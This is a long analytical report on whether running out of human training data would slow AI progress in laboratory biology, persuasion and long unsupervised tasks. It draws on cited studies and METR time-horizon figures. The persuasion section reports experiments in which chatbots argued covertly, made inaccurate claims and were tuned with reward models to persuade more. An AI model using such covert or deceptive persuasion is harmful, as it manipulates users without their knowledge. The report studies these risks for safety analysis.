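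Simulation removes that need during training. Turner describes a test by Sequitur Research in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan and carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, operating instruments, recovering from mistakes and interpreting results without help. Practice in such a simulator could teach a model to plan and to keep track of its samples. But it can't teach the model anything about living cells that the simulator's designers didn't know, and troubleshooting is hard because cells behave unexpectedly.

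In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to look for a cheaper way to make a protein outside living cells. The model proposed recipes, robots mixed and measured them, and the results went back to the model for the next round. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested about 36,000 recipes, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40%.

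That is a lot of experiments, but few attempts by the standards of reinforcement learning. If a developer used each of those 21,336 programming tasks 25 times, with eight attempts each time, software would check about 4.3 million attempts, more than a hundred times the number of experiments. The recipes were also all variations on one process, so a model trained on them would learn a lot about making proteins this way but little about why a different experiment failed.

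People still do much of the work in other automated laboratories. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs that controlled a robot and its instruments, while the researchers designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged whether each criterion was met. If people judge every result, a laboratory can't produce training data much faster than they can work.

It is also uncertain whether language models learn from laboratory results they see during a task. One earlier study found that models chose much the same experiments whatever the results had been, while another found that capable models benefited substantially from seeing the results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) repeated the comparison on experiments that switch off genes to find out which ones matter. It showed models their earlier choices with or without the outcomes, and found that models from several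 developers did learn from the outcomes. Automated laboratories could therefore help a model during a project even if they produce too little data to train on.

### Design models and the sequences they learn from

A shortage of human writing would hardly affect models that learn from genes and proteins. Epoch AI has catalogued 1,196 AI models in biology, and the largest groups design proteins and small molecules, which include most drugs. The models train mainly on sequence data, which machines read from living things, and the supply is still growing quickly. GenBank, the main public archive of DNA sequences in the United States, grew from about 25 trillion letters to 34 trillion between its annual reports for 2024 and 2025. That is 36% in a year, whereas Villalobos and colleagues took 10% as the upper limit for growth in web text.

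More sequence data doesn't always add information, because laboratories sequence many near-copies of the same genomes. A sequence also doesn't show what a protein does. Someone has to make the protein and measure it to find out, and such measurements are much scarcer than sequences. The study of filtered protein models found only 31 sets of these measurements for viruses.

Companies increasingly keep the best measurements to themselves. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that Isomorphic Labs attributed large gains in its drug-design system to private data and methods, and that Boltz signed an agreement to train models on Pfizer's data. The OpenFold consortium released all its training data, but NTI doesn't consider this typical. Private data widen the gap between laboratories that can still buy data and those that can't, even when both have all the public sequences.

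General chatbots have begun to learn from sequences too. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave 22 language models the beginnings of 668 little-studied proteins from bacteria and similar microbes, and asked them for the next building block. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time, beating every open protein model in the comparison. Its accuracy fell to 9% when Tu shuffled the order of the building blocks, so it had learned something about real sequences.

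Models from OpenAI and Google did barely better on real proteins than on shuffled ones. Almost nobody has written about these proteins, so training on text about biology can't explain Claude's result. Tu also found that the recent Claude models did better on larger protein families, as one would expect if Anthropic had trained them on protein sequences. A developer short of text therefore has another large source of biological data, and at least one is apparently using it.

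Governments and developers can restrict this source more precisely than they can restrict text. The genome model Evo 2 was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, with viruses that infect complex organisms left out, and it predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses hardly better than chance. But anyone with the missing sequences could train the model further on them, as in the protein experiments.

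For that reason, some researchers want to control the data as well as the models. In February 2026 a group of them proposed "Biosecurity Data Levels" in the journal *Science*. Most biological data would remain open. Access would be stricter for data that link a pathogen's sequence to dangerous properties, such as how easily it spreads, and users of the most sensitive data would need approval. The case for this approach is that measurements of these properties are rare and expensive, so people without access can't easily replace them. The main argument against it is that the same data help researchers design vaccines and watch for outbreaks.

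Such rules would slow dangerous biological design more than other biological design, because they apply only to the data that make design dangerous. A general data shortage would not be limited to those data. The rules would affect a laboratory with plenty of text as much as one without, so any slowing they cause would be separate from the effect of running out of text.

### Compared with general science benchmarks

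A shortage of training text should slow progress on recalling facts more than progress on calculation or reasoning. Tests of specialised biological knowledge consist mostly of recall, while broad science benchmarks mix all three, so scores on the biology tests would probably rise more slowly. The practical delay could still be short, because models already outscore experts on several of these tests.

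How much progress on troubleshooting would slow depends on which data runs out. If only web text stopped growing, developers could keep buying notebooks and expert-written tasks, and progress might slow only a little more than on general science benchmarks. If they also lost access to paid experts, it would probably slow more, because troubleshooting would depend on experiments that take days, while mathematics and physics would still have problems that software can check. The invented figures used earlier gave biology a delay of 10 to 108 months, and 108 now looks too long for troubleshooting. The *LabBench* hints suggest that models have more knowledge than they apply, and any improvement in general reasoning could help them apply some of it.

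Hands-on laboratory skill develops slowly and depends little on new text, so a shortage of training data would barely change its pace. Beginners have to practise for weeks, and robots need people to set up much of their work. Better advice can reduce the number of failed attempts, but existing text may already be enough to train models that provide it. If a new laboratory trial found that 2026 models greatly increase the number of beginners who finish the work, a later data shortage could not undo that increase.

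## Persuasion

Persuasion, like laboratory work, is slow to check, because someone has to find out whether an argument changed a person's mind. Persuasion here means a measured change in what people believe or do after a message or conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes it from manipulation, which deceives people instead of giving them reasons they can inspect. Experiments often mix the two, since a model can invent a statistic in an otherwise honest argument.

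A model can argue well without persuading anyone. In *This House Debates AI*, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters, and five raters judged each debate. It had a win rate of 51.2% and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters. The ratings measure how good the arguments looked to the raters, who could award a debate to one side without changing their own opinions.

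Persuasion also differs from reach, the number of people who get the message. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) treats receiving a message and accepting it as separate steps. A data shortage could affect how well a model argues, but it has little effect on how many people choose to talk to it about politics.

### A slow and noisy reward

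A developer could train a model to persuade by rewarding it when listeners change their minds. The developer can measure this by asking people for their opinions before and after a conversation, but the measurements are noisy. As a made-up example, suppose one style of reply moves people by 10 points on a 100-point scale and another by 12, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. The developer would need nearly 1,600 conversations in each style to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At nine minutes per conversation, testing both styles would take about 470 hours of people's time.

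People also can't be reset between attempts the way a programming task can. Hearing one argument affects how someone responds to the next, so the developer has to compare attempts made on different people. To train for lasting changes of opinion, the developer also has to wait weeks or months for the reward.

Finding enough people for an AI to practise persuasion on would be harder than paying them. Matching the 4.3 million attempts in the earlier programming example would take 4.3 million nine-minute conversations, which would cost under £8 million at £12 an hour. But the largest published experiments on AI persuasion collected about 91,000 persuasive conversations in five months, and at that pace 4.3 million would take about 20 years.

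### What makes a model persuasive

Those experiments are also the best evidence on which kind of data the skill needs. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after. The researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and separately varied the models' size, training and instructions.

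| Change | Gain in persuasion (points) | Effect before the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more pretraining compute | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, companies' finished models | 0.6 | 9.8 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 | 8.5 |

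Most of the starting figures come from the published version of the study, in which Hackenburg and colleagues added them.

The first row allows a rough estimate of how much a text shortage would slow gains in persuasion. Under the Chinchilla rule, the historical 2.4-fold yearly growth in text corresponds to 5.8 times more compute. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that growth would add about 1.2 points of persuasion a year. The true loss is probably smaller, because the three smallest models in the experiment were all trained on the same 2.4 trillion tokens and differed only in size, and a laboratory without new text can still build bigger models.

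Among models whose developers had done the final training, Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. By one estimate, xAI's Grok-3 used about 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o, yet it shifted opinions by 9 points, while a newer version of GPT-4o shifted them by almost 12. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, later tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. All of them were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. These companies presumably train on much the same public web, so something other than the quantity of text must explain much of the gap.

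A small amount of targeted data can make a model more persuasive. The reward model was a copy of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Even at 3,000 tokens each, these conversations would be less than a millionth of Epoch AI's estimated stock of public text.

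The measured outcomes seem to have mattered more than the wording, since Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations and detected no gain. But imitation and the reward model differ in other ways too, and the reward model added only 0.6 points to companies' finished models, perhaps because their drafts varied less. The biggest gain in the table came from OpenAI's own update to GPT-4o, and outsiders don't know what data went into it. So the experiment is good evidence that post-training can matter more than another tenfold increase in scale, but weaker evidence that a small set of labelled conversations would do much for today's best models.

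### More claims, true or false

Models were more persuasive when asked to use facts and evidence than when asked to tell stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. When asked for facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the study's conditions.

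Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. In fact-checking, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate when it was using the facts instruction, compared with 78% otherwise. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, and they don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

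A shortage of training text would probably reduce a model's accuracy more than its ability to persuade. A model that has never read the relevant report can look it up or make something up, and a listener often won't notice if a statistic is wrong. Errors can matter more in laboratory work, where a wrong temperature can ruin an experiment.

### Debate champions and canvassers

The 2025 study compared models mainly with each other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The skilled people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did eight hours of paid research on average and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved participants' opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points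 more.

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study and practise against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap to 4.1 points. The models normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Limiting the AI to roughly human length and speed cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and eliminated its advantage over the coached debaters. At that length and speed, the models of early 2026 were about as persuasive as a very good debater. The rest of their lead came from speed, which a data shortage can't reduce.

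Professional canvassers did no better than the debaters. The AI also beat them at raising money for Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised funds for between 2016 and 2023. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again after a median of ten months, the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after four and a half months. The study used paid volunteers talking by text to strangers, so it doesn't show how the AI would compare with a friend or a doorstep canvasser. It shows that models have passed expert level in this setting, but because it didn't vary their training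 data, it provides little evidence about which data made them this persuasive.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In both studies, the researchers made sure a persuasive conversation took place. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot and had participants use it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight more weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation.

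If one survey question is treated as a vote, the eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point and the open conversation moved it by 21. The 1-point estimate has a confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect may be zero, although a more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect.

The chatbot had few openings to raise basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more chances. Rarity doesn't explain everything, because users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably a weak argument. The sentences naming basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

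The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within the same survey. In the 2025 experiments, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the 21 points faded at that rate, 8 or 9 would remain, still far more than 1.

Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions and tested only one issue, which few Americans feel strongly about. A company that trained a model for covert persuasion might do better, but nobody has measured that. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues more broadly that persuasion in studies doesn't translate to the real world. The field experiment supports his view on covert persuasion by a chatbot, but it didn't test campaigns that openly text voters or fraudsters who pick victims willing to talk.

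### Data that could still grow

Chat logs will keep growing after public text stops growing, because hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. Few of those conversations are about politics. Elections and voting made up about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. Even that share could provide plenty of data. A service with a hypothetical 100 million conversations a week would collect 510,000 about elections, nine times as many as the 2025 reward model learned from. But logs rarely record what users believed before or after the conversation.

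AISI, which funded the 2026 study, treats that missing label as valuable. Its policy is to keep most of the transcripts private, partly because others could use transcripts marked with outcomes to train persuasive models.

User ratings are plentiful too, but they measure whether people liked a reply, not whether it persuaded them. Velez and colleagues generated covertly and openly persuasive replies to the same messages and scored them with a model that predicts user preferences. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training on ratings could therefore make a model less likely to argue openly, even though open argument is the kind that persuades people.

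Experiments on a company's own platform would supply better labels. A shopping assistant could try two ways of recommending a product and immediately record who buys it, without a survey. Because software can check whether a sale happened, training a model to sell is more like training it to program than training it to change someone's politics. However, skill at selling might not carry over to changing attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work finding that effects on attitudes and on behaviour could be uncorrelated. Experimenting on users could also drive them away, since participants in the covert group rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

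If only web text runs out, a company with a popular chatbot can still collect conversation logs and run experiments with human listeners, so its models' persuasiveness should improve with less of a slowdown than their general capability. A laboratory that gets no new human data of any kind would lose both sources and have to rely on old conversations and simulated listeners.

### Simulated audiences

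A simulated listener is a model that plays the person to be persuaded, and a developer can reset it and run it millions of times. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports training a model with 3 billion parameters against a single simulated listener. The model became more persuasive to that listener and to two other models it had not trained with, though frontier models remained better. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a way to read the listener's belief from its internal probabilities after every turn, so that the persuader gets a reward for each reply instead of a single reward at the end. In those tests, the skill also carried over to unfamiliar model listeners.

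Practicing persuasion on models is useful only if people react in similar ways. The evidence on that is mixed. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, reports that GPT-4's forecasts of experimental effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. The forecasts were too large, with a calibration slope of 0.56, so a predicted gap of 10 points would correspond to a real one of about 5.6. In a second set of very large studies, the correlation was only 0.39, so the forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation. Models also reproduced only 46–63% of interactions, in which effects depend on one another or on circumstances, compared with 73–81% of main effects.

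Making the simulated people more lifelike may not help. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared simulated answers with those of 59,508 people in 62 countries. The answers' apparent realism was only weakly related to how well they predicted an intervention's effect, and choosing models or prompts for realism sometimes made the predictions worse.

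Some model listeners are also too easy to persuade. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found that AI assistants with no initial opinion adopted the persuader's side in 84% of conversations with the strongest persuader tested and 77% with the weakest. These were ordinary assistants, which developers may have trained to be agreeable, so listeners instructed to play sceptical voters might be harder to persuade. But a model can't learn much about arguing better from a listener that gives in to almost anyone.

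Simulation looks more promising when it starts from real measurements. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) concludes that polling many models can't replace real people and that simulations are most reliable when grounded in data from the same survey. The 2025 reward model was in effect a grounded simulation, and it made open models more persuasive to real people. A cut-off laboratory could keep using one like it. But as its models learned to argue in new ways, their conversations would become less like those the reward model had learned from, and the models might learn to exploit its mistakes. The laboratory couldn't easily detect this without new volunteers. So persuasion would probably slow more than mathematics or programming, where the checks stay reliable.

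### Limits set by listeners

Progress in persuasion may slow whether or not training data runs out, because people can only be persuaded so far, and some already agree. In the 2026 study, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among participants fairly opposed to the policy and 3.7 among those fairly supportive. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI lowered people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but didn't raise it when the model argued for what they already thought.

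Reading speed also limits persuasion. Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, went with a gain of about 4 points. Tripling it again would mean about 110 claims in a 14-minute conversation, or one every seven or eight seconds. People can also learn to resist. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who first did an exercise about how language models learn had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by an AI. If half of them would otherwise have been persuaded, the exercise would lower that share to 37%. The result only just reached statistical significance.

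Nobody knows the upper limit of AI persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best combination of the methods they tested would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed. The AI models in the 2026 study averaged 13.9 points, but the two studies used different issues and control groups, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The 15.9-point estimate also applied only to the methods of the time, so it doesn't establish a limit on how far people can be persuaded.

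If persuasion has a ceiling not far above today's models, a data shortage would lower scores only slightly at any given time but would noticeably delay reaching a given score. Suppose the ceiling is 16 points and today's models are at 14. Suppose also, using invented rates, that a laboratory with plenty of data closes half the remaining gap each year, while one cut off from new data closes a quarter. Their scores would never differ by more than about 0.6 points, which even a large experiment could easily miss. But the first laboratory would reach 15.5 points in two years, and the second would need almost five.

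## Carrying out long tasks without help

Carrying out a long task means working towards a goal for hours, days or weeks, tracking progress and correcting mistakes without a person stepping in. Such tasks can always be made longer, whereas persuasion may be close to a limit set by how far people can be persuaded.

This ability matters for safety largely because it makes other skills more dangerous. A criminal has to supervise a model throughout an attack if it can follow a plan for only an hour, but if it can keep going for a week, one person could leave many copies running attacks at once. People also get fewer chances to notice that an unsupervised model is doing something they didn't intend. And a model that could complete AI research projects might speed up progress in every capability, including cyberoffence and biology.

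### What people don't publish

People publish the results of long work far more often than a record of how they did it. A programmer may spend two days on a bug, test five explanations and then change ten lines of code. The project's public history contains those ten lines and perhaps a sentence about them. A model trained on that history can learn what a good fix looks like, but not how the programmer ruled out the first four explanations.

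The data on AI research has the same gap. Forethought points out that code is abundant but that much less data shows research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth running. More web pages of the usual kind wouldn't fill this gap because they rarely show that judgement, so developers would lose little training data on long tasks if the web stopped growing.

### How METR measures long tasks

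METR's time horizon is the standard measure of how well models carry out long tasks without help. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced it as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. To measure task length, they timed skilled people on two existing collections of tasks and 66 new short ones.

METR gives each model six attempts at every task, then fits a curve that relates success to the time the task takes a person, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One can write the curve as

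chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where t is the human time, H is the time horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, a model with a horizon of 40 hours succeeds at 80% of ten-hour tasks. The horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long the model runs. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

| Model | When METR published the estimate | 50% time horizon |
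|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The last figure comes from a new set of tasks, which METR presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. AISI had earlier derived a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results since late 2024. Both doubling times fit the table fairly well, because going from GPT-5's horizon to 40 hours takes a little over four doublings and METR published the two estimates 15 months apart.

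The pace has surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

### How far the measurements can be trusted

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the estimate for any single model. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6's horizon a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is this wide because METR's earlier task collection had few very long tasks and often relied on guesses of how long a person would need. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

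In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum writer carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take people through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons changed more, rising by 28–47% when people's failed attempts were counted. The check did not test whether METR hired better people for the harder tasks. If it did, the doubling time could be wrong.

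Some tenfold increases in a model's time horizon are much easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for models than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models had passed the easy range by the time of o3, yet their horizons have kept doubling at least as fast since then. This counts against the idea that horizons grew quickly early on only because short tasks differ little in difficulty.

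A bigger problem is the kind of task METR can use. Most tasks in its earlier collection come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that software can check, and the person timed on it was new to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to work that a new hire or freelancer could finish in that time. Models do worse on messier work, and their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

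For the November update, METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models designed tests of AI ability, and the METR staff who scored them considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

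Other testers have found the same gap between long coding tasks and ordinary office work. Epoch AI and METR's MirrorCode benchmark lets models code for weeks at a time to rebuild existing programs, some with tens of thousands of lines. Bogaart and colleagues report that the best model had scored 56% as of July 2026. But when Epoch AI gave six models its own staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the six included the two models at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

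These results probably reflect what developers can train on. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found since the first reasoning models was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and may not hold where answers are harder to check. A shortage of human data could therefore leave METR's trend on coding tasks almost unchanged while slowing progress on the messier work people would want done.

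### Why practice costs more as tasks get longer

A model that practises on long tasks gets less feedback for each hour it works. If the only reward is a pass or a fail, each attempt provides at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question. Ten-minute attempts can therefore provide up to six bits an hour, while ten-hour attempts can provide at most 0.1.

The maximum applies only when passing and failing are equally likely. If a model passes with probability p, the average information in a verdict is

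−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This comes to 0.47 bits when p is 10% and 0.08 when p is 1%. A ten-hour task that the model almost never completes provides less than a hundredth of a bit per hour.

Developers can run thousands of attempts at once, but they still have to wait for an attempt to finish before they can score it. Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 1,000 rounds, each starting from the model that the previous round improved. The rounds take about a week if each attempt lasts ten minutes, and nearly 14 months if each lasts ten hours. Developers can save time by overlapping the rounds, but the model then learns partly from attempts by an out-of-date version of itself.

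In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord compares practice (reinforcement learning, or RL) with pretraining. He estimates that each token in pretraining gives the model at most about 16 bits of information at the start and about three for most of training, once the model can predict much of the text. During practice, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it gets a single bit. Ord guesses that this rises to a million tokens for tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Overall, he estimates that practice provides between a thousand and a million times less information than pretraining for the same amount of computation.

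Yet practice has clearly worked. Ord explains this by saying that practice teaches narrow skills in great depth, whereas pretraining improves thousands of skills that nobody chose. He cites DeepMind's early game-playing systems, which became superhuman at individual Atari games but usually got worse at learning a second game after training on the first. If he is right, developers who replace text with practice will get models that excel at the long tasks the developers selected but improve less at everything else.

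Ord acknowledges that a bit count doesn't measure how useful the information is. The exact wording of a hasty forum comment may contain hundreds of bits that no one needs, while a single bit can show that a model's whole plan failed. His figures are also upper limits, since a model may not absorb all the information available. They are good evidence that practice on long tasks takes a lot of compute, but they don't show how quickly a model will improve.

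### Getting more from each attempt

One remedy is to reward intermediate steps. If a ten-hour task has 20 checkpoints, each with its own pass or fail, an attempt can provide up to 20 bits, or two bits an hour. That is a third of the rate for ten-minute attempts. Simulated computer intrusions already have such checkpoints.

However, someone has to choose the checkpoints, and in research the right steps are often unclear until the end. For example, a scientist who drops a promising idea after two days may have made the best decision of the project. Forethought expects rewards for intermediate steps to bring one large increase in practice data, but no continuing growth.

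A second remedy relies on transfer from short tasks. If a model has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour of work, a five-hour horizon corresponds to a 13% chance per hour, and a 40-hour horizon to 1.7%. A developer could then extend the horizon eightfold just by making the model more careful in each hour, without training it on week-long tasks.

METR's results show that random slips don't explain all failures on long tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If slips were the only cause, almost all the tasks would have had mixed results. Many of the consistent failures must come from something the model can't do, and greater care wouldn't fix those. Models may also be able to learn some habits only from long tasks, such as noticing days later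 that a decision was wrong.

### Recordings of human work

A third way to get data on long tasks is to record people doing them. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, an AI developer would have 300 years of experience in four months. That is about 17,000 working weeks, close to the number of tasks (21,336) that one project extracted from public code, though each week of recording would cover much more than one of those tasks. OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models for training. At that rate, four months of recordings would cost about $100 million per job.

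Leading companies could afford this for a few important occupations. But recordings leave out most of what a person is thinking, and a model that only imitates them is unlikely to become much better than the people recorded. Employers may also refuse. Forethought notes that companies selling AI to businesses now promise never to train on their customers' data. It thinks AI developers could overcome employers' reluctance by paying high prices or offering models that only the employer can use, but accepts that some managers would hold out and some employees would resist training their replacements.

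Logs from deployed agents are a fourth source and cost almost nothing extra to collect. When an engineer asks an agent to repair a program, the log contains the steps missing from the web: the request, every command, every error and often the engineer's corrections. A company whose agents do millions of tasks could gather far more records of long tasks than anyone has ever published.

Few of the logs include a reliable record of whether the agent succeeded, because a user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. The logs also cover only the work that people already trust an agent to do, which excludes many of the tasks on which a developer most wants to improve the agent.

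A shortage of public text wouldn't affect recordings or logs. The fully cut-off laboratory would lose the recordings and the human half of the logs, but it could keep its agents' commands and the computer's responses. That would preserve much of the value for programming, where the computer's response often shows the mistake, but little for work in which the important feedback is a colleague's objection.

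### AI research as the hardest case

AI companies have the best data on long tasks in their own field, since they can study every in-house failure. Even so, their agents' results are uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

If three hours is typical and b is 1 in METR's formula, OpenAI's agents had a horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2.6 hours in October. That is one doubling every 4.6 months, not much slower than METR's trend. But the October horizon is about a fifteenth of a working week. Researchers may have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, in which case the horizon grew faster than this estimate.

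Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a much larger gap at 80% reliability. He estimates that extrapolating from benchmarks gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure. That puts the internal figure at about 12 minutes. Naam concludes that benchmark-based forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice.

His comparison has some weaknesses. He inferred the 26.7 hours from Epoch AI's index instead of using a METR measurement. Real workloads may also include tasks that are impossible or that lack information the researcher forgot to mention, and no agent could complete 80% of those. But the low figure suggests that task length isn't the main obstacle in real research. If it were, agents would be much more reliable on half-hour tasks.

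Success also varied widely between types of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Developers can test whether serving code is fast and correct, so one might expect the opposite pattern if models simply did best where software can check the result. The poor result could be because companies keep most serving code private, but it could equally be because these tasks are harder or because each test ties up expensive chips.

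Even so, AI may already be speeding up research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's benchmark progress had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the increase but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

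John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, said in the discussion Patel hosted that the gains have stayed moderate because research gets held up wherever a model has worse judgement than people or can't check itself well enough. A model that writes far more code than a person therefore doesn't make that person a hundred times as productive.

### Would a data limit stop AI from improving itself?

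If AI could do AI research as well as people do, the amount of human text might matter much less, because research would speed up and some of it would go into making models learn more from the same data. Forethought argues that data limits could significantly delay AI reaching that level but would not prevent progress from accelerating afterwards.

The first half of the argument depends on how well practice on one research task carries over to others. If it carries over poorly, a company may need recordings or environments for most parts of a very varied job. Forethought treats this as plausible but does not estimate the delay.

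The second half begins when a company's AI systems alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. Forethought reasons that progress would then come mainly from better methods, which achieve the same ability with less computation and data. Researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment, so research can speed up without a growing supply of data.

Data quality would become a problem at that stage. Until now, developers have improved their data largely by getting more out of human experts and the things people have built, such as complex software. Once models are better than the experts, they have no better examples to copy and have to make their own. Forethought thinks they can, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, but improving data this way would take longer.

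Models would also have to learn research techniques that no human has written about. Today's models learned about the Transformer, the design behind almost all of them, from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. If an AI invents a replacement, there may be only a few AI-written papers on it. The next model might then be worse at research with the new technique than its predecessor was with the old one. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". Companies could deal with it by generating many varied examples, making models learn from less data, or avoiding some new techniques, but all three would slow progress.

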